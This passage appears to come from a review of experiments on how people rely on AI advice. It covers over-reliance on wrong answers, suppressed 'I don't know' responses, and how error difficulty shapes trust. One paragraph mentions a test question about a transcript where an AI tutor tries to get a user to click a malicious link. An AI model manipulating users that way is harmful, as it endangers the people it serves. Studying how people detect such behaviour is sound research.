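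Checking was possible for many questions. Participants earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each question and could use the internet. They could also use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some people in the unassisted group may have used a different chatbot.

On the questions about suspicious assistants, the model's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, unlike the confidence scores in the noisy-image experiments. People could not have used the model's confidence to decide which answers to distrust, and would have had to find the warning signs themselves.

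Subtasks reduced accuracy overall because the final answers were wrong on all 17 questions of one type. One of these questions was about a transcript in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split the question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, but none addressed whether the tutor was suspicious. On the other 105 questions, accuracy rose from about 25% for people without help to about 31% with subtasks.

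The gain was largest on factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32% to 49%. These questions often required several separate facts, which people could search for individually. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 36% to 17%. The model sometimes answered every subtask with high confidence and without requesting input, so nothing prompted people to look for its mistakes. The samples for each question type were small, with only 12 questions in the science group.

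Xu and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to over-rely on the AI when they work on subtasks, because they do not see the model's answers. But they describe a method in which participants saw the AI's proposed answer to each subtask. The final answer also came from the AI, and on the reading questions people contributed to fewer than 1% of the subtasks. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the whole arrangement worked and are weak evidence of how people treat advice.

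### Film details that the AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which the AI was wrong nearly every time. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, but did not know which model it was.

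The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and they used this model because it almost always got them wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers but don't measure how often current AI systems give them.

When people could consult the AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments also varied payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, people could request the AI's answer, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

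| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

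Press reports combined figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All these figures are based on the paper, but the "I don't know" figures come from the second experiment, where such responses fell the most. The accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2% in the paper, are averages for the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures are for the unpaid groups in Study 2.

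Accuracy alone understates the damage, because a wrong answer is usually worse than "I don't know". Without payment, people gave wrong answers about 45% of the time when they had no AI and about 89% of the time when they had it. In Study 3, the payment rule would have cost the average participant about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure, and paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 74%. Given that confidence, their decision to answer made sense. Their mistake was to trust an AI on minor visual details, though they may reasonably have expected it to get these right if chatbots had usually answered their questions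 about films correctly.

### What payment recovered

Unpaid participants with the AI seem to have copied most of its answers. Of the model's 18 recorded answers, the researchers accepted one as correct (a green turtle) and may have accepted another (a white uniform with dark blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and these participants scored between 7% and 11%.

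Some participants who copied the AI's wrong answers would have been right on their own. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so accuracy of 27% without the AI and 7% with it implies that about 20% of answers went from right to wrong. Not all of those right answers would have reflected knowledge, because the scoring accepted some vague guesses. For the question about a character's vehicle, "a car" counted as correct, while the AI's suggestion, "Fiat 500", was wrong.

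The effect of payment in Study 4 is more direct evidence of whether people couldn't detect the AI's errors or didn't try to. Participants with the AI saw the same kinds of wrong answers whether or not they were paid, but payment doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%. It made no difference to people without the AI, so it did not simply improve participants' memory or lead them all to search online. Paid participants must have rejected more of the AI's answers, but the researchers did not record whether they relied on memory or checked elsewhere.

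In both Study 3 and Study 4, payment closed a little over a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without the AI. At least that much of the gap came from people not trying hard enough to catch errors. The rest may come from errors they could not detect, but some of it may come from errors they would have caught for more than 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. This goes somewhat further than the payment results, which show only that some people had unused capacity.

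All six questions were hard, so the experiments cannot show whether reliance grows with difficulty. They also don't show what people would do if the AI were usually right and failed only on the hardest questions.

### When people could have caught the error

Reasoning puzzles make it easier to tell whether people could have noticed a mistake, because solving them doesn't depend on remembering a film. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A few seconds of arithmetic are enough to rule out the tempting answer that the ball costs 10 cents, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

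Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles of this type. Some could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Some of those who followed a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway, since people without the chatbot solved only 46% of the puzzles. But the chatbot also misled people, since accuracy fell to 31.5% on puzzles where it was set to give a wrong answer.

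An essay by Shimabukuro (2026) reports that, in a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, incentives raised the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, though people still followed most of them. The increase suggests that many had not tried to check the answers without incentives. But the incentives came with feedback after each puzzle, so people may also have learned that the chatbot was unreliable.

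People who did better on a short intelligence test were also less likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. Relevant experience seems to help people detect the AI's errors, but the tutors still missed most of them.

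People can reject bad advice without detecting the error in it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested non-experts on an art task and professionals on skin conditions. In the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of about −0.42). Some of them were probably sceptical of all the advice and could not tell which parts were wrong. A reminder to be careful could similarly prevent some errors while making people reject good answers.

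*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) reports a similar result for 118 students who answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. Whether the advice was correct made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave it.

How much harm wrong advice does also depends on how many people would have been right without it.

| Experiment | Accuracy without the advice | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
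|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, top two answers | 19% | 25% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no payment | 27.5% | 9% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, with payment | 29% | 16% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 46% | 31.5% |
| *Measuring Human Resilience*, art | 51% | 34% |
| *Measuring Human Resilience*, dermatology | 51% | 44% |

Wrong advice can lower accuracy only among people who would otherwise have been right. If a question is hard for both the person and the AI, few people would have been right without the advice. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues found no average harm, but it cannot fully explain it, because the film questions were almost as hard and advice on them did great harm. Xu and colleagues' participants also had time and pay to look things up, and they saw two competing answers instead of one.

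The professionals lost less accuracy than the non-experts, although both groups were right about half the time without advice. Dermatology professionals who were right at first kept their answer in 85% of cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 67% in the art task. The tasks differed too much to attribute this difference to expertise alone. The professionals also switched less often when they were wrong and the AI was right (10% of cases, compared with 31%), so they may have followed advice less often in general.

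### A trial that varies difficulty and correctness

In August 2026, Yunshu Cao registered a trial that would fill one of the gaps. In *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), about 600 people in China and the United States will each complete eight reasoning and decision-making tasks with AI recommendations. The tasks are easy or difficult and the recommendations right or wrong, in all four combinations. The main outcome is whether people answer correctly, and the secondary outcome is their confidence. The registry lists no results, and the trial is due to end in February 2027.

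Comparing people's accuracy with right and wrong recommendations at each level of difficulty will show how strongly their answers depend on the AI. Suppose accuracy on easy tasks is 90% with a right recommendation and 80% with a wrong one, while on difficult tasks it is 80% and 40%. The gap would grow from 10 to 40 points, showing that the AI had more influence on difficult tasks.

The gap could grow even if people tried just as hard, because someone who checks every recommendation as carefully as possible will still miss more errors on tasks they understand less well. Cao does not list checking time as an outcome, and the registered design does not vary the reward for being right. If half of the participants could earn a large bonus for being right, and their gap on difficult tasks were smaller than the other participants' gap, that would suggest people can detect some of these errors when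 they try.

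## Judging an AI by the difficulty of the tasks it fails

People who cannot spot an AI's mistakes can still avoid many of them if they know which kinds of tasks it tends to get wrong. Usually nobody tells them, so they judge from the successes and failures they happen to see. For example, someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may wonder whether to trust its advice on tax law.

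AI systems often fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. Among people, those who fail at easy tasks usually fail at hard ones too, so it would be reasonable to distrust a human adviser who could not count letters. People who expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks as they do may reject its advice where it would help most, or trust it where they would do better alone.

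### Bidding for an AI that draws diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults how well an AI tool drew diagrams from written prompts, then measured how much the participants would pay to use it.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The simplest had three nodes in a row, and the most complex had seven nodes and a fork or similar complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants guessed each result in advance, earning 10 cents for each correct guess, and then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

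They then saw sketches of eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one. A successful drawing earned them 50 cents. After each bid, the computer picked a random price. If the bid was at least that high, the participant paid the random price and used the tool. Otherwise, they paid nothing and could not use it.

This method, which economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, gives people a reason to bid exactly what they think the tool is worth. Suppose someone believes the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes using it worth 30 cents on average. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 35, they overpay by 5 cents. If they bid 20 and the price is 25, they miss an average gain of 5 cents. A bid of 30 avoids both mistakes, and bidding less never lowers the price.

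A risk-neutral user values a gamble at its average payoff. The table compares the actual bids with the bids a risk-neutral user would make if they expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Risk-neutral bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, and both decreases were statistically significant. But their bids fell by only 6 cents, while risk-neutral bids would have fallen by 20 cents. Their bids were furthest below the risk-neutral level when the tool had performed best.

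Participants' doubts about their own prompts may explain part of the shortfall. In the demonstration, the prompts supposedly came from another person, but participants had to write their own for the new diagrams. Someone who expected only 60% of their prompts to be good enough would bid 27 cents after seeing one error, which matches the actual average. But the same person would bid 21 cents after three errors and 15 after five, so these doubts cannot explain why the bids changed so little.

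People may also have relied on what they already believed about AI. Someone who expects AI tools to succeed 90% of the time, and gives this belief as much weight as the ten diagrams, would expect a success rate of 90%, 80% or 70%, depending on their group. If they also trusted 60% of their own prompts, they would bid 27, 24 or 21 cents, which are exactly the averages that Anthis and colleagues found. Other explanations would fit too. For example, people who were unsure what to bid may have chosen something near the middle of the scale. The low bids are therefore not good evidence that people undervalued the tool.

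### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

The difficulty of the failed diagrams may still have affected bids. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 4 cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so failing on easy diagrams could have mattered as much as making two more errors. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 5 cents, but even the difference in bids between one error and five was only about that large.

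Ratings of how useful people expected AI to be, from statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", did differ. Relative to the ratings from before the experiment, they were lower when the errors had been on easy diagrams (p = 0.036). This evidence is weak because the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference only in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The statements are also about AI in general, so someone could agree with them a little less without changing their mind about this tool.

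In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 10 cents less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. But the standard errors in this analysis may be too small. One comparison within a single group of about 100 people has a standard error of about 1 cent, about the same as that for the comparison of all 577 participants. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as coming from eight people.

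### Did people learn where the tool fails?

Average bids don't show whether people bid differently for simple and complex diagrams, which is the adjustment that matters most for relying on an AI sensibly. People who saw the tool fail only on complex diagrams should have bid less for complex diagrams than for simple ones. People who saw it fail only on simple diagrams should have bid more for complex ones, as long as they trusted their own prompts.

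In the groups with five errors, the tool succeeded on all five diagrams of one kind and failed on all five of the other, which is the clearest pattern possible. Suppose half the new diagrams are simple and half complex, the pattern continues, and the user's prompts always work. Someone who learned only that the tool fails half the time would bid 25 cents for every diagram, while someone who learned that it fails on the complex ones would bid 49 cents for each simple diagram and nothing for each complex one. The second person's average bid would be 24.5 cents, almost the same as the first person's.

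If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, however, the person who knows only how often the tool fails and bids 25 cents each time gains about 6 cents per diagram. The person who has also learned where it fails gains about 12.5 cents, or twice as much.

Anthis and colleagues report bids only as averages over all eight diagrams, so their results do not show whether people made this adjustment. They also asked people how many attempts each diagram would take, and people generally expected complex diagrams to take more. But people might have expected this regardless of which errors they had seen. The researchers have published the data, and comparing each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams would answer the question.

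Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern of errors may not put people off if it is easy to notice. Calculators are much better than people at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and people use them without hesitation. The researchers propose a further experiment in which the errors depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

### Why failing an easy task looks worse

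Two earlier studies had led Anthis and colleagues to expect a larger effect. One of them, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), starts from a model of how people judge one another. In this model, more able people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. Failing an easy task is therefore stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

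Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak AI solves 80% and 20%.

| Result | Chance with a strong AI | Chance with a weak AI | Chance that the AI is strong, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
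| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |

This reasoning is correct if "easy" and "hard" describe what the AI finds easy and hard. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people use human difficulty instead, which they call human projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 1, people assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for the AI as for them, and when λ is 0, they know which tasks are actually hard for it.

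To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy hardly changed with human difficulty. Newer models would presumably solve nearly all of them, but the experiment only required an AI whose failures did not depend on how hard people found the problems.

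In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, predictions fell by about 6.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved about 80% of both.

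Expecting ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems was reasonable, although wrong in this case. The classifiers in the noisy-photograph experiments became less accurate as people did, and GPT-5-mini tended to fail on the questions that people got wrong.

These beliefs would also give people a reason to rely more on ChatGPT for hard problems. They expected a random person to solve about 85% of the easiest problems and 30% of the hardest, so they expected ChatGPT's lead to grow from 5 points to 35. Its true lead on the hardest problems was about 60 points, while on the easiest problems ChatGPT did about 10 points worse than people. Someone who acted on these beliefs would be right to turn to ChatGPT more as problems got harder, but would trust it too much on easy problems and not enough on hard ones.

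Dreyfuss and Raux then tested how people react to a single result. Participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, saw it solve or fail another problem, and predicted again. The estimates imply that their confidence in ChatGPT fell by about 5 points more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, since solving a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

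The 5-point effect is compatible with the bids for diagrams, because a 5-point drop in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents, which is well within the interval from Anthis and colleagues' data. Their participants also saw a summary of the tool's overall error rate, so they had less need to infer its ability from the difficulty of the diagrams it got wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to strange answers in a field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were more natural than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more natural mistake than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more natural mistakes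 chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Only 3.3% (about 15 people) and 1.3% (about 6) went on to use the chatbot.

### Errors that people do not notice

The other study that Anthis and colleagues cite seems to show a larger effect, but much of it comes from errors that people missed. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people 30 sentences each, suggested whether each sentence described a laptop or a jacket, and asked if they agreed.

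Three groups of 45 people read ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product. Each group saw eight wrong suggestions, all on sentences of one type, so the true accuracy was always 73%. At the end, participants estimated how many of the 30 suggestions had been right.

| Where the eight errors were | Estimated accuracy | Suggestions people agreed with, all 30 sentences | Suggestions people agreed with, the ten sentences with the errors |
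|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 58% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% | 67% |

Participants received no feedback, so they could count an error only if they noticed it. When two of the ten suggestions were right, participants agreed with 21% of suggestions on the easy sentences, so they caught nearly every error. On the impossible sentences they agreed with 67%, so even if they accepted both correct suggestions, they must also have accepted nearly five of the eight wrong ones.

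Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily and so have more influence on people's estimates of accuracy. But the errors people missed are enough to explain the whole difference in estimates, without any extra penalty for failing at something easy. The share of suggestions that people agreed with differed by 22 points between the easy and impossible conditions, while their estimates of accuracy differed by only 12.

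People did not know who or what had made the suggestions, so the study is not specifically about AI, but it identifies a problem for anyone who learns about an AI from ordinary use. If the AI's errors are harder to notice on hard tasks, people will think it is better at those tasks than it is. Projection has the opposite effect, because it leads people to expect more failures on hard tasks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often people find out the right answer.

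### When the AI's strengths are ordered differently

With feedback, people can learn that tasks harder for humans are not necessarily harder for an AI, but some still draw the wrong conclusion. In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people solved 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

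Someone who projects human difficulty onto the AI will doubt this policy. If they use the AI only for green problems, they see it do far better than people, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to be better at the blue problems too, since people find those easier. If they use it only for blue problems, they see it do worse than people and conclude that it must be hopeless at the green ones, where it would nearly triple the success rate. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who projects completely will never settle on using the AI for just one type of problem.

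In the experiment, 117 people made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved the problem. They then decided who should handle ten problems of each type. For about half the participants, the AI was named Morgan, had a human-like logo and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, it was a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal terms.

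| | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| Used the AI only for the harder problems | 55% | 73% |

Using the AI for everything would solve an average of 13.2 of the 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using people only. Over-adoption therefore did fairly little harm here, much less than rejecting the AI would have done.

Most people chose the best policy even when the AI had a name, so they were not projecting completely. The experiment also made the pattern unusually easy to learn, because participants saw many results for two colour-coded types of problem, which the instructions described as grade-school and high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who were not given those descriptions, the black-box presentation again reduced the share who used the AI for everything but did not lead more people to choose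 the best policy. Many had misjudged which problems were harder for people.

There is also evidence from outside mathematics that the order can differ. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that image classifiers make consistently different mistakes from people, even when the classifiers are more accurate overall. People seem slow to allow for such differences. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

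### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

People may use the same chatbot for tasks as different as correcting grammar and planning a holiday. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge an AI afresh when the task changes. They gave 240 people ten questions on each of three tasks, in random order. A simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures.

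Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher. If people had learned the AI's true accuracy on pictures and grammar, those who had just done the picture questions would start the next task with estimates about 18 points higher than those who had just done grammar.

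Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants thought they were using the same AI, and its performance on one task could reasonably be evidence of its general quality. Some people may also give higher ratings throughout, which would look like carryover, although the analysis partly allows for this. The concern is that people may generalize too far. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer many easy questions correctly may expect too much of it on questions it usually gets wrong, such as the film questions given to the model in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

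Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. That average is misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback, while the rest changed by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. The 95% figure leaves out every case in which people did not react, so it does not mean that they learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

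People's estimates of the AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own ability had modest effects on whether they used the AI. If someone had a 50% chance of letting the AI answer, estimating its accuracy 20 points higher would raise that chance to about 59%, while 20 points more confidence in their own ability would lower it to about 42%. By contrast, someone who always chose whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right would switch completely as soon as one overtook the other.

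Biswas and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on an AI depends more on how accurate they believe it is than on how accurate it actually is. The best evidence comes from people's estimates of the AI's accuracy at the start of each new task. After controlling for what people believed at the end of the previous task, the researchers found that the AI's actual accuracy on that task had no detectable effect on these estimates. The evidence from people's choices is less direct. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the task itself. But among people who faced the same AI on the same task, those who thought it more accurate relied on it more.
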